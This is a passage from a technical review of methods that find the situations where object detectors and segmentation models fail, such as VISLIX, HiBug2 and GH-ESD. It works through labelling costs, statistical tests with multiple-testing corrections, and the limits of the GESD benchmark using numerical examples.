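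Two datasets can also follow different annotation rules without either being wrong. KITTI separates pedestrians, seated people and cyclists, while COCO has one class for people. In *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (2023), Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues trained and tested a model on both COCO and Sama-COCO, a relabelled version of COCO, and concluded that annotation style affects the results. The effect of changing only the training labels can be modest. In *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025), training on COCO labels corrected with the help of models raised Faster R-CNN's AP on Sama-COCO from 34.3 to 35.4.

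Differences in labelling probably account for only a small part of the drop from COCO to COCO-O. The new COCO labels lowered the scores in the table above by 4 to 5 points, while Faster R-CNN loses 21 points on COCO-O. But labelling alone could explain a gap of only 2 or 3 points between two domains or classes.

### What better labels cost

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) measured how long annotators took to label pedestrians in KITTI. The times below are totals over all annotators who worked on an object.

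| Task | Time per box |
|---|---|
| Draw a box directly | 44 seconds |
| Mark a point, then draw and combine several boxes | 93 seconds |
| Answer "Is it a pedestrian?" (11 people) | 38 seconds |
| Answer "Is it a human?" and "What is the activity?" (11 people each) | 57 seconds |
| The same two questions, with more answers for unclear cases | 78 seconds |

A single yes-or-no answer takes about 3.4 seconds, but each object takes 38 seconds because 11 people answer. At that rate, adding one attribute to all of COCO-O's boxes would take about 280 hours. Five attributes would take 1,400 hours, close to the 1,500 that GESD required. Questions such as "What is hiding this bicycle?" would probably take longer to answer than yes-or-no questions.

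Rare slices take more labelling time. If 5% of bicycles are behind people, finding 384 such bicycles means labelling about 7,700. At 44 seconds to draw each box and 38 to answer one question about it, this takes about 175 hours for one slice of one class. Outlines take even longer. ACDC's labels took 3.3 hours per image, or more than 13,000 hours in total.

Spending less on annotators can make labels worse. In the KITTI study, the cheapest check, a single question about pedestrians, introduced several hundred new errors. Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed.

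Software can reduce the work by listing detections that match no label, so that people check only those. On all four datasets in the 2026 benchmark, simply sorting these detections by confidence beat three methods designed to find label errors. At its best setting on COCO, sorting found 51% of the label errors, and 38% of the detections it flagged were real errors. In the earlier pedestrian study, the software missed up to 66% of the errors, mainly because the detectors hadn't drawn a box there. This kind of search won't find a bicycle behind a person if the annotator and the detector both overlook it, and that bicycle may belong to the slice the engineer is looking for.

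### Cheaper labels and the errors they bring in

Adding attributes only to the objects a detector gets wrong saves time, but it doesn't give the miss rate for objects with a given attribute, because it doesn't show how many of them the detector found. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 bicycles, and 60 of those 100 are behind people. If 60% of all the bicycles are behind people, the detector misses 10% of those bicycles and 10% of the rest, so bicycles behind people aren't a failure slice.

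A random sample of correct detections solves this. Suppose the engineer labels 200 of the 900 bicycles that the detector found, and 20 of them are behind people. That suggests about 90 among all 900, and adding the 60 that the detector missed gives 150 behind people in total. The miss rate is then 60/150, or 40%, compared with 5% for the other bicycles. The engineer has labelled 300 bicycles instead of 1,000. The estimate is less precise, with a range of roughly 32% to 53% from the sample alone, but the miss rate is still clearly higher for bicycles behind people.

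To build GESD, Zhang and colleagues also started from errors, which they pooled from several models. Annotators reviewed every relevant object, so the error rates are calculated over all of those objects. The team then replaced all predictions outside the defined slices with the correct labels. This makes it easier to check a search method, because every remaining failure belongs to a defined slice. But the remaining errors no longer show how often the models fail overall.

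Vision-language models can annotate images with attributes far faster than people can. Zhang and colleagues matched descriptions to images in NICO++, an image classification benchmark, and measured how many of the ten best matches were correct.

| Model | Correct among the top ten | Time per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 51% | 0.1 seconds, excluding preparation of the images |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69% | 10 seconds |
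| GPT-4o | 71% | 5 minutes |

If Qwen2.5-VL-7B takes as long to process an object as an image, it could check one attribute for every box in COCO-O in under five minutes. Newer models may well be more accurate than these older ones, but three wrong matches in ten is a lot, especially among the matches the model was most confident about.

Even a much better tagger has trouble with rare attributes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 bicycles are behind people, and the tagger is right for 90% of these and 90% of the others. It tags 140 bicycles as behind people, 45 correctly and 95 wrongly. If the detector misses all 50 bicycles behind people and no others, the miss rate among the tagged bicycles is 45/140, or 32%, instead of 100%. Having people check the 140 tagged bicycles would remove most of this error with much less work than checking all 1,000.

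The software that renders a scene has exact information about every object in it, including what hides the object and by how much. An engineer could render 384 bicycles at each of several degrees of occlusion, or the same bicycle with and without a person in front. Rendering removes the shortage of examples and most labelling mistakes, but a detector may fail on a rendered bicycle because it looks artificial.

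Editing synthetic images to look more realistic can leave them with labels that no longer match. KubriCount, a synthetic dataset for testing how well models count objects, uses generative image editing on rendered scenes. According to Voxel51, a company that sells software for inspecting image datasets, an automatic check by Gemini 3 Pro rejects about 20% of the edited images at first and about 5% after three rounds of editing. Gemini 3 Pro is a vision-language model and can miss errors, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many faulty images remain in the dataset.

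Rendered scenes also can't show how often a bicycle stands behind a person on real roads. And they only include arrangements that someone thought to render, so a detector's weakness on any other arrangement would remain undiscovered.

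## How failure slices are found automatically

Suppose a test set has 1,000 labelled bicycles and a detector misses 200 of them. The labels contain only boxes and class names, and an engineer wants to know what kind of bicycle the detector tends to miss. The engineer could look through the 200 misses for ideas, such as "bicycles partly hidden by a person", but would also have to check each idea against the 800 bicycles the detector found. Slice discovery methods automate some or all of this work. Some group the errors and then try to describe each group. Others start with descriptions, either short tags or full phrases, and test which ones are associated with errors.

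### Clustering the errors

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method of the first kind, for image classifiers. It uses CLIP, a network that gives images and text comparable embeddings, so the embedding of a photograph of a crowded street is close to that of the words "a crowded street". Domino computes an embedding for every image, then fits a statistical model that groups the images by their embeddings, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions. One group might contain similar street photographs in which the classifier missed a bicycle. Finally, Domino looks for a phrase whose embedding is close to the group's.

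An embedding of the entire image is too coarse for a detector, so VISLIX, by Yan and colleagues, computes one for each detection error and each correct detection. For a missed bicycle, it uses the labelled box and a second region twice the size, which may include the person in front. It takes three slightly different crops of each region, passes them through the image encoder of BLIP-2, a vision-language model, and averages the results. It then concatenates the two averages into one vector that covers both the bicycle and its surroundings.

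The next steps use only the errors. An algorithm called UMAP reduces each vector to 10 numbers, chosen to keep similar errors close together. A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups the errors into dense clusters and labels isolated ones as noise. Each cluster becomes a candidate slice.

A dense cluster of misses isn't proof of a weakness, because the detector may have found many similar bicycles. VISLIX therefore adds nearby correct detections to each cluster. Let v₁ to vₙ be the vectors of the errors in a cluster. The cutoff is the average distance from an error to its nearest neighbour in the cluster:

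d = (1/n) Σ_i min_{j≠i} ‖v_i − v_j‖

A correct detection joins the slice if its distance to the closest error is less than d. The software can then calculate the slice's precision and recall.

This rule probably makes many slices look worse than they are. Suppose a cluster contains 20 missed bicycles behind people, and the detector found 30 others just like them, so the true recall is 60%. Because d is an average, many of the 20 misses are further than d from their own nearest neighbour and would fail the test applied to the found bicycles. If half of the 30 found bicycles fail it and are left out, the measured recall is 15/35, or 43%.

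The counts can also be tiny. VISLIX lets users create slices by typing a description, and one expert used this to check whether a car detector had trouble in snow. The slice had 5 false positives and 8 missed cars, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which imply only three correct detections. If the slice had included three more cars and the model had detected them all, recall would have been 0.43.

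### Why a cluster may have no clear description

An embedding mixes many properties, including colour, viewpoint, background and image quality, so two bicycles can be close together because of any of them. A cluster of 20 missed bicycles might contain eight behind people, seven on cobbled streets and five in front of shop windows, with no property that all 20 share. Bicycles behind people can also be split across several clusters, for example one for markets and another for road crossings. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) made a similar objection to clustering in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* and preferred groups defined by a few explicit values, such as "country = Germany".

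Even when the members of a cluster share a property, someone has to recognise it. Earlier work proposed that users inspect the members of each slice and identify what they have in common, according to *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people use these methods.

VISLIX automates this step with two models. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answers predefined questions about each error, such as whether something blocks the view of the object. GPT-3.5 then generates up to ten follow-up questions for LLaVA and writes a short explanation of the error. GPT-3.5 also summarises each cluster by combining the explanations closest to the average, which cover at most 80% of the errors. This leaves out unusual explanations, some of which may be hallucinations.

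The final summary can still be wrong. In one slice from a dog detector, the individual explanations mostly described the detector finding only part of a dog, and mentioned towels and pillows nearby. The summary instead described the detector as mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog. A language model will also write a fluent summary for a cluster whose members have nothing in common, so a fluent summary is not evidence that the cluster is coherent.

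Yu and colleagues make coherence part of the search itself. Their method links each object to its nearest neighbours in embedding space and gives each object a weight w between 0 and 1. It chooses the weights that maximise

Σ_i w_i ℓ_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij

where ℓ_i is the model's loss on object i, q_ij is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the importance of coherence. The weights may add up to at most a fixed share of the dataset, and the objects with the highest weights form the slice.

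Suppose the slice can hold three bicycles. Three missed bicycles with no links between them score 3. Two missed bicycles and one found bicycle, all linked to each other in both directions, score 2 + 6λ, so the method selects this second group if λ is above 1/6. Because the method needs only a loss, it also works for detectors. The group it selects is compact only in the sense that its members are close together in the embedding space, and the engineer still has to work out a description.

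### Searching combinations of tags

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) avoids this problem by starting with descriptions. It uses a GPT model to list attributes of the object, its background and the whole image. Some attributes come from prompting the model for them directly, and others from prompting it for differences between pairs of images in the dataset or for factors that make the task difficult. Each attribute has a fixed set of tags, such as "yes" and "no" for "occluded", or "high", "medium" and "low" for "background clutter". The model then tags the whole dataset. This takes about 30 minutes for 10,000 images with 50 parallel requests, and the engineer can reuse the tags for every detector tested on those images.

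A slice is a combination of tags, such as "occluded: yes, clutter: high, time: evening". With n attributes of t tags each, the number of combinations of exactly k tags is

C(n, k) × t^k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes. Here are the numbers for 20 attributes with four tags each:

| Tags per combination | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 2 | 3,040 |
| 3 | 72,960 |
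| 4 | 1,240,320 |

HiBug2 avoids checking most combinations of tags. Adding a tag to a combination never increases the number of matching objects. If only eight bicycles have the tag "night", no combination that includes "night" can match more than eight bicycles. The search therefore starts with single tags, drops those with fewer than 10 matches, forms pairs from the rest, and continues in the same way with larger combinations. With four attributes per combination, this was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination against all the data.

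The search can't use the same shortcut with error rates, because adding a tag can raise or lower them. Suppose the detector misses 15% of 200 occluded bicycles and 10% of 100 red ones. It could still miss seven of the 12 bicycles that are both red and occluded, or 58%. A search that skipped every tag with a low error rate would never reach that group.

After the search, HiBug2 drops any tag combination on which the model does better than on one of the shorter combinations it extends. This removes tags unrelated to the errors. A remaining combination counts as an error slice if the model's average performance on it is at least 0.2 below the overall average. For detectors, the performance measure is the average IoU.

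The resulting lists are very long. Chen and colleagues tested four detectors on cars and pedestrians in 2,481 KITTI images, using combinations of three tags. They found 2,014 error slices for the detector with the fewest and 4,808 for YOLOv8, almost two for every image. Most of these can't be separate weaknesses. An object with 20 tags belongs to 1,140 combinations of three, so the same few badly detected cars can produce many slices. In an experiment on image classification, training on examples from one slice also improved accuracy on slices that shared a tag with it.

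Tags also lose information about how objects relate. "Bicycle, occluded, person nearby" describes both a bicycle behind a person and a bicycle behind a tree with a person standing next to it. A tag such as "occluded by: person" would solve this case, so Zhang and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they treat it as a structural limit of tags. The more serious difficulty is that a person or model has to propose that attribute before the search begins.

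### Testing conditions written as phrases

In GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues replace tags with conditions written in ordinary language, which they call hypotheses. The method collects them in two ways.

First, a language model receives a short description of the task and lists situations in which the detector might miss a bicycle, give it the wrong class or mistake something else for one, such as "bicycle lying on the ground" and "bicycle at night". The model also lists broader attributes worth investigating, such as occlusion. For each attribute, a vision-language model describes marked regions in a sample of the images. A language model then extracts the values that occur, such as "by person" and "by car", and turns them into phrases like "bicycle partly hidden by a person". This second method can find conditions typical of the dataset that a general list would leave out.

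Next, the software tests every condition on every relevant object. It gives a vision-language model the image, the coordinates of the bicycle's box and the condition, with an instruction to answer "yes" if the region matches and "no" otherwise. Rather than using the answer itself, it reads the logits for the two words, z_yes and z_no, and calculates the score

c = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

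With logits of 2 and 0, the score is 7.39/(7.39 + 1), or 0.88, and with equal logits it is 0.5. Asking the model to state a number directly worked less well.

The last step checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. The software discards objects with a score of 0.5 or less and sorts the rest. It moves a window along the sorted list and fits a straight line to the objects in each window, with the score on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical axis. The slope of that line is

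slope = Σ (c_i − c̄)(ℓ_i − ℓ̄) / Σ (c_i − c̄)²

where c̄ and ℓ̄ are the averages within the window. GH-ESD keeps the condition if the steepest slope in any window is above 0.2. Zhang and colleagues chose this test because a fixed limit on the error rate is hard to set and because a vision-language model sometimes sees matches that aren't there. They argue that such false matches won't produce a stable upward slope.

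The table gives scores for ten bicycles on the condition "partly hidden by a person", with three different sets of detector results.

| Score | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | missed | found | missed |
| 0.90 | missed | found | missed |
| 0.85 | missed | found | missed |
| 0.80 | found | missed | missed |
| 0.75 | missed | missed | missed |
| 0.70 | found | missed | missed |
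| 0.65 | found | found | missed |
| 0.60 | found | missed | missed |
| 0.40 | found | found | found |
| 0.10 | missed | missed | found |

The last two bicycles drop out because of their low scores. With a window of five bicycles, the other eight give four windows. In case A, the second window runs from 0.90 to 0.70, with losses of 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The average score is 0.80, so the slope is (0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05)/0.025, or 4. The four slopes are 2, 4, 4 and 2. The steepest is well above 0.2, so GH-ESD keeps the condition. This is the right decision if the pattern holds for more bicycles.

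### When the steepest slope misleads

In case B, the detector found the three bicycles that match the condition best and missed four of the five that match it less well. A line fitted to all eight has a slope of about −2.4, so misses become rarer as the match gets better. But the method uses only the highest of the four window slopes (−6, −6, 0 and 2), so it keeps this condition too.

Results like case B often arise by chance. Suppose the condition has no effect and each of the eight bicycles is as likely to be missed as found. Of the 256 possible outcomes, 205 (80%) have at least one window with a slope above 0.2. Larger windows reduce the noise, but a slope of 0.2 is so small that one window would need about 1,200 bicycles for the slope to be twice its standard error (the usual size of a chance fluctuation). This assumes that the detector misses half of the bicycles and that their scores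 are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.

Case C shows the opposite mistake. The detector missed all eight bicycles that match the condition and found the two that don't, so the condition describes a clear failure slice. But the cutoff at 0.5 removed the two bicycles that the detector found. The loss is therefore 1 for every bicycle in every window, so all the slopes are zero and the method rejects the condition.

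Cases B and C arise because the method tests for a trend, whereas a failure slice is defined by comparing a group's average loss with the overall average. An engineer can check for a failure slice directly by comparing the miss rates above and below a score of 0.5, which are 100% and 0% in case C. With more objects, this comparison would find the slice that the slope doesn't reveal.

The score also measures how strongly the vision-language model favours "yes", not how much of the bicycle is hidden, and this can depend on how clear the scene is. A large bicycle behind one person may get 0.95 and a tiny one in a distant crowd 0.60, even if the crowd hides much more of the tiny one. Detectors find large objects more easily, so misses could become rarer as the score rises, even though occlusion does cause misses. Something like this may have happened with "very distant cars", a condition that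 GH-ESD rejected because the error trend was inconsistent. Hoiem and colleagues found that object size was the best single predictor of a miss, so distance probably does make a difference.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that uses Spearman's rank correlation. The software ranks the objects by score and by loss, giving tied objects their average rank, and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two rankings. It keeps a condition if the correlation is at least 0.5 and the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if score and loss were unrelated.

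For the eight bicycles in case A, ρ is 0.76. Only two of the 70 ways to distribute four misses among eight bicycles give a positive correlation that high, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, and case A passes. Case B has a correlation of −0.55 and fails, as it should. Case C still fails, because the correlation is undefined when every loss is the same.

This version is better because it uses the overall order and explicitly allows for chance. Zhang and colleagues call their test "multi-scale", which presumably means they apply it to windows of several sizes. If so, choosing the best result would bring back some of the original problem, unless the p-value accounts for that choice.

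### Thousands of candidates

A p-value below 0.05 is reasonable evidence when the engineer tests a single condition chosen in advance, but a search tests many conditions. Chung and colleagues point out that with only eight independent tests at that threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

Suppose 100 of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations from the previous section describe real weaknesses, and the test detects 80 of those. It will also flag about 5% of the other 3,566, or 178, by chance. The engineer gets a list of 258 slices, and 69% of them are false positives.

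Small groups cause many of the false alarms. HiBug2 accepts groups of 10 objects and applies its limit of 0.2 without a significance test. Suppose a detector misses 20% of all bicycles regardless of their tags, and the limit applies to the miss rate instead of IoU. A group of 10 then counts as a slice if it has at least four misses, which is 0.2 above the overall rate. This happens by chance 12% of the time. For a group of 100, the chance of at least 40 misses is negligible. *FreaAI* (2021), which describes a slice-finding tool, also warns that small slices are more likely to be artefacts.

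The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, as *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) explains. With 3,666 tests, a slice's p-value would have to be below about 0.000014. This keeps the chance of reporting any false slice at 5% or less, but it also misses many real ones.

An engineer who plans to look at each slice anyway can probably accept a few false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed for that. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), which uses the procedure in another field, gives the quantity it controls, the false discovery rate:

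FDR = E[false discoveries / all discoveries]

To keep this rate at 5%, the software sorts the p-values of all m conditions from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k/m. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then keeps that condition and every one before it. Suppose the engineer tests ten conditions, and these are the six with the lowest p-values:

| Condition | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
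|---|---|---|
| partly hidden by a person | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| lying on the ground | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| at night | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| seen from the front | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| with a child seat | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| next to a red car | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, all six would pass. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first four. Bonferroni, with a limit of 0.005 for every condition, keeps two.

Zhang and colleagues report that the rank-correlation version of GH-ESD remains stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The correction works on p-values, so it can't be applied directly to the steepest slope. An engineer could get a p-value by shuffling the hits and misses among the bicycles 1,000 times and recalculating the steepest slope each time. If 300 of the shuffles produce a slope at least as steep as the real one, the p-value is about 0.3. Each shuffle's steepest slope is chosen from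 the same set of windows as the real one, so the p-value also accounts for picking the steepest window.

Slices overlap, which complicates the correction. "Hidden by a person" and "hidden by a person at night" share many bicycles, so their tests aren't independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier performs unusually, uses the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which holds under any dependence. For 3,666 tests, its p-value thresholds are about one-ninth as large.

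*SubROC* also reduces the number of tests by searching for groups in one part of the data and testing only the most promising ones on the other. An engineer with 1,000 bicycles could search through thousands of combinations on 500 of them, pick the best 20 and test only those on the remaining 500. If all 20 were false, about one would pass at the 5% level, compared with 178 in the example above. But splitting the data leaves each group with only half as many bicycles in the test, which matters most for rare slices.

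Significance alone isn't enough in a very large dataset, where even a difference of one percentage point can have a tiny p-value. Chung and colleagues therefore also require a minimum effect size:

φ = √2 × (L_S − L_R) / √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

Here L_S and L_R are the average losses in the slice and in the rest of the data, and σ_S² and σ_R² are the variances. If a detector misses 40% of bicycles behind people and 10% of other bicycles, the variances are 0.24 and 0.09 and the effect size is 0.74. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Their software also controls false discoveries during the search with a procedure called α-investing, which starts with an allowance for false discoveries. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and each discovery restores some of it.

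### False alarms and faulty outlines

When a detector misses a bicycle, the software can describe the region in the labelled box and compare it with the bicycles that the detector found. A false alarm has no labelled box, so GH-ESD uses the box that the detector drew. It phrases the condition in terms of what might really be there, such as "a stroller that looks like a bicycle". It compares false alarms with the detector's boxes that did contain bicycles, so the error rate is FP/(TP + FP).

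This rate counts only the objects that the detector drew boxes around. Any stroller boxed as a "bicycle" is an error, so the error rate for strollers is 100% even if the detector correctly ignored 95 strollers and drew boxes around only five. Measuring how often strollers cause false alarms would require a list of all the strollers in the images, which a dataset labelled for bicycles doesn't have.

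The slope test also has a weakness here, because it partly relies on the vision-language model's mistakes. A perfect model would give high scores only to boxes that contain strollers. All of those boxes are errors, so the slope would be zero, as in case C. The slope can be positive only if some real bicycles also score above 0.5.

VISLIX clusters false alarms and misses together, which can be useful when they share a cause. In one cluster, from airports, its car detector missed cars behind luggage carts and mistook trucks for cars. Zhang and colleagues criticise VISLIX and HiBug2 for calculating errors per image. This is only partly fair to VISLIX, which calculates slice precision and recall from individual detections. However, when Yan and colleagues measured slices again after retraining a detector, they used all the objects in an image as an approximation.

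In segmentation, a model can find a bicycle but outline it badly, for example by including the legs of the person in front. GH-ESD compares the predicted outline with the labelled one and draws a box around the pixels where they disagree. The vision-language model then receives either that box or a point inside the region, together with a condition such as "bicycle touching a person's legs".

Correctly outlined bicycles have no region of disagreement, so the whole object is used instead. This means whole bicycles are compared with fragments, such as a strip of trouser leg along a wheel. A vision-language model may well answer differently for a fragment just because of its size and shape, so a trend could appear even if the condition had nothing to do with the error. Using the whole bicycle as the region in both cases would avoid this, but would give the model less indication of where the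 mistake is.

Yan and colleagues leave segmentation to future work, partly because it is unclear how to define the surroundings of an irregular shape. Semantic segmentation labels also don't separate touching bicycles, so the software can't count how many similar bicycles the model got right.

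## How well slice discovery works

A search method might report that a detector tends to miss closed umbrellas. Researchers can check such reports on images where the detector's failures are already known, or measure its accuracy on more closed umbrellas. They can also retrain the detector with extra weight on the reported group and see whether it improves.

### A dataset with known slices

*SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version of GH-ESD and the dataset now called GESD. The dataset contains 5,000 images from COCO, 3,769 from KITTI and 3,347 from a public face detection set. The team ran four detectors (a YOLO model, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and DETR) and one segmentation model, Mask R-CNN. Three experts described 42 failure slices from the pooled errors, half for detection and half for instance segmentation. Annotators then identified the members of each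 slice and corrected their boxes and outlines.

Some detection slices consist of missed objects, such as open suitcases, and others of false alarms, such as dumpsters mistaken for trucks. The segmentation slices include beds whose predicted outline also covers the pet lying on them. The slices range in size from 12 to 2,449 members.

The dataset's 42 slices are less varied than their number suggests. Seven of the 21 detection slices are about faces. Six groups, including closed umbrellas and open books, appear in both the detection and segmentation lists, each with the same number of members in both, so there are probably only 36 distinct groups.

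### Precision at k

A search method ranks objects by how well they match a description. Precision at k is the share of the top k that belong to the slice the experts defined:

precision at k = (members of the true slice among the top k) / k

One of GH-ESD's descriptions was "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Eight of the ten bicycles that matched it best belonged to one of the experts' slices, so its precision at 10 is 0.8. Each true slice gets the score of the best-matching group the method found, and the final result is the average of these scores.

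On the 21 detection slices, GH-ESD scores 0.73 at k = 10, and HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags, scores 0.63. At k = 5, with HiBug2 using the same language model as GH-ESD, GH-ESD scores 0.78 and HiBug2 scores 0.77. That difference is about one object out of 105 (five for each of the 21 slices), so an engineer who looks at a handful of examples to understand a slice would hardly notice which method found them. The choice matters more for someone who wants to collect many examples for retraining.

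Even the larger lead is uncertain. GH-ESD's scores for individual slices range from 0.2 to 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the 21 slices are a sample of all the slices one might test, the average has a margin of error of about 0.10, as large as the lead over HiBug2. Comparing the methods slice by slice would give a more precise estimate of the lead.

The first version of the paper reported a much larger lead. It compared GH-ESD with detection adaptations of HiBug, the predecessor of HiBug2, and FACTS, a clustering method for image classifiers. At k = 10, HiBug scored 0.31 and FACTS 0.28, while GH-ESD already scored 0.73. The lead over tag-based search has since shrunk from 0.42 to 0.10 because the competing method is better. Developers who test their own method against others have little reason to tune the others well, so a comparison by an independent team would be more convincing.

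For segmentation, GH-ESD averages 0.805 at k = 10, with a perfect score on eight of the 21 slices and zero on one, surfboards lying on land. The supplement gives no segmentation scores for HiBug2, so it's unclear whether GH-ESD is better at segmentation slices or these slices are easier. Six groups appear in both the detection and segmentation lists, and their results suggest that scores for single slices are noisy. With the same description, "closed umbrella", GH-ESD scored 0.6 in detection and 1.0 in segmentation. For open books, it scored 0.9 in detection and 0.6 in segmentation.

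Precision at k also doesn't measure how much of a slice a method finds. GH-ESD has a perfect score for red traffic signs mistaken for stop signs, a slice with 2,449 members. Its best description was "red octagonal object near stop sign", which wouldn't cover round or triangular signs. The score would be the same if the description fitted only ten of the 2,449 members.

### The right objects with the wrong description

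The descriptions that GH-ESD found don't always mean the same as the experts'. These are some of the pairs behind its scores:

| Experts' slice | Best-matching description | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a car missed | out of focus person | 0.9 |
| Aeroplane outline too large because of occlusion | airplanes with custom paint jobs | 0.9 |
| Apple logo segmented as an apple | partially occluded apple | 0.7 |
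| Stroller mistaken for a bicycle | folding bicycle | 0.2 |

People behind a windscreen often look blurred, which probably explains the first pair. But an engineer who read "out of focus person" might collect blurred photographs of pedestrians, which would do little to help the detector find people in cars. The result still scores 0.9, which is nearly perfect, because the score depends only on which objects are in the group. The average of 0.73 therefore overstates how well the method works for an engineer who reads the descriptions.

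Choosing the best match for each slice also favours methods that produce many groups, and HiBug2 produced 3,666 to GH-ESD's 102. If a slice made up 10% of the objects and a method drew groups of ten at random, the precision of a single group would average 0.10. The best of 102 groups would average about 0.39, and the best of 3,666 about 0.54. The effect is smaller in practice because real tag combinations overlap, but GH-ESD's true advantage over HiBug2 may still be larger than the gap in their scores.

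At one minute per description, an engineer could read GH-ESD's list in under two hours, while HiBug2's would take about 61 hours.

Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether the descriptions meant the same as the experts'. In the first version of the paper, GH-ESD's 102 descriptions covered 90% of the experts' slices, and 74% of the descriptions matched an expert slice. The adapted HiBug produced 38,639 tag combinations, which covered 57% of the slices, and 54% of the combinations matched one, even under a looser standard.

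The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may match its own phrasing more readily than a string of tags. The judge's instructions also used "faces with extreme head tilt" as an example of a good match for a face that isn't upright, and GH-ESD gets credit for this same pair in the detection results. One slice out of 21 makes little difference to the total, but a check by people who didn't know which method had produced each description would be better evidence.

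### Finding known slices and finding new ones

The team replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct label, which makes the slices stand out more than they would in real predictions. Suppose a detector misses half of the bicycles behind people and 20% of all other bicycles, and "behind people" is the only bicycle slice in the dataset. After the replacement, it still misses half of the bicycles behind people but none of the others, so the gap in miss rate grows from 30 percentage points to 50.

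A false slice can't arise by chance among the ordinary bicycles either, because no missed ones are left. A method that often raises false alarms on real data could therefore look reliable on GESD.

The replacement also removes any weakness that the experts overlooked. If the detector failed on bicycles in shop windows and nobody defined that slice, the dataset now records all those bicycles as found, unless they also belong to another slice. A method that proposed the slice would get no credit for it. GESD measures how well a method recovers failures that three people had already noticed, although the main reason to search automatically is to find the ones that people miss. About a quarter of GH-ESD's descriptions matched none of the experts' slices, and the cleaned data can't show whether these were mistakes or discoveries.

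The same cleaning affects the evidence for GH-ESD's slope test, which keeps a description if errors become more common as objects match it better. Zhang and colleagues found that the test's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 3.7% higher on average than that of a simple limit on the error rate. It also depended less on the chosen threshold. The advantage is small, and removing scattered errors makes the chance patterns that cause wrong results in the slope test rarer.

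The main reason to analyse objects separately, rather than whole images, is that correct boxes elsewhere in an image can hide a miss. The measured evidence is much weaker support. It comes from a single slice, "faces partially hidden by objects", where precision at 10 was 0.80 for object-level analysis and 0.60 for image-level analysis, a difference of two faces.

### Does GESD test failures under distribution shift?

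Zhang and colleagues don't state which images the five models trained on. If the general-purpose detectors trained on COCO, as is common, the COCO images in GESD are ordinary test images for them, and KITTI's street scenes are a mild covariate shift. COCO has no class for faces, so the face results must come from models with other training data. The published scores combine all the sources, so readers can't tell from them whether slice discovery works better or worse on shifted images.

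Some of the slices resemble semantic shift. COCO has no classes for strollers or dumpsters, so when a detector trained on it labels a stroller as a bicycle, it mistakes an unknown object for a known one. But strollers probably appear unlabelled in many of COCO's training photographs, so they are more familiar to the detector than a new kind of object would be.

Distribution shift could make slice discovery harder. A vision-language model may be less accurate at judging whether a bicycle is behind a person when the image is foggy or a sketch. The detector also makes more errors of every kind on such images, so a particular weakness stands out less. An engineer could test this by defining the same slices in clear and foggy images and comparing a method's precision between them.

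### Easier tests from image classification

Most earlier tests of slice discovery use image classifiers with a weakness that researchers built in on purpose. The Waterbirds dataset, for example, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, so the classifier tends to fail on waterbirds over land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blonde hair, which is far more common among the women than the men. In one version of NICO++, 95% of the training images in each class share a typical setting.

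The table shows precision at 10 on these datasets and on GESD's detection slices, from the first version of the paper:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ | GESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 | not tested |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

A perfect score on Waterbirds evidently doesn't predict a high score on other benchmarks. Domino and FACTS both have perfect scores on Waterbirds, but Domino scores only 0.27 on NICO++ and FACTS scores 0.28 on GESD. FACTS was designed for whole images, however, and adapting it may have lowered its GESD score.

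GH-ESD also had hints on two of these datasets. Its language model starts from a short description of the task. The Waterbirds description mentioned that the birds had been moved onto different backgrounds, and the NICO++ description listed all six settings, such as grass, rock and water. These details make it fairly easy to guess that the background might cause errors. GESD is a fairer test in this respect because its task description names only the class to detect and general types of error.

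### What people conclude from a slice

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested how well people describe the groups of images that methods like Domino produce. The participants were 15 computer science students who had either taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or worked in the field.

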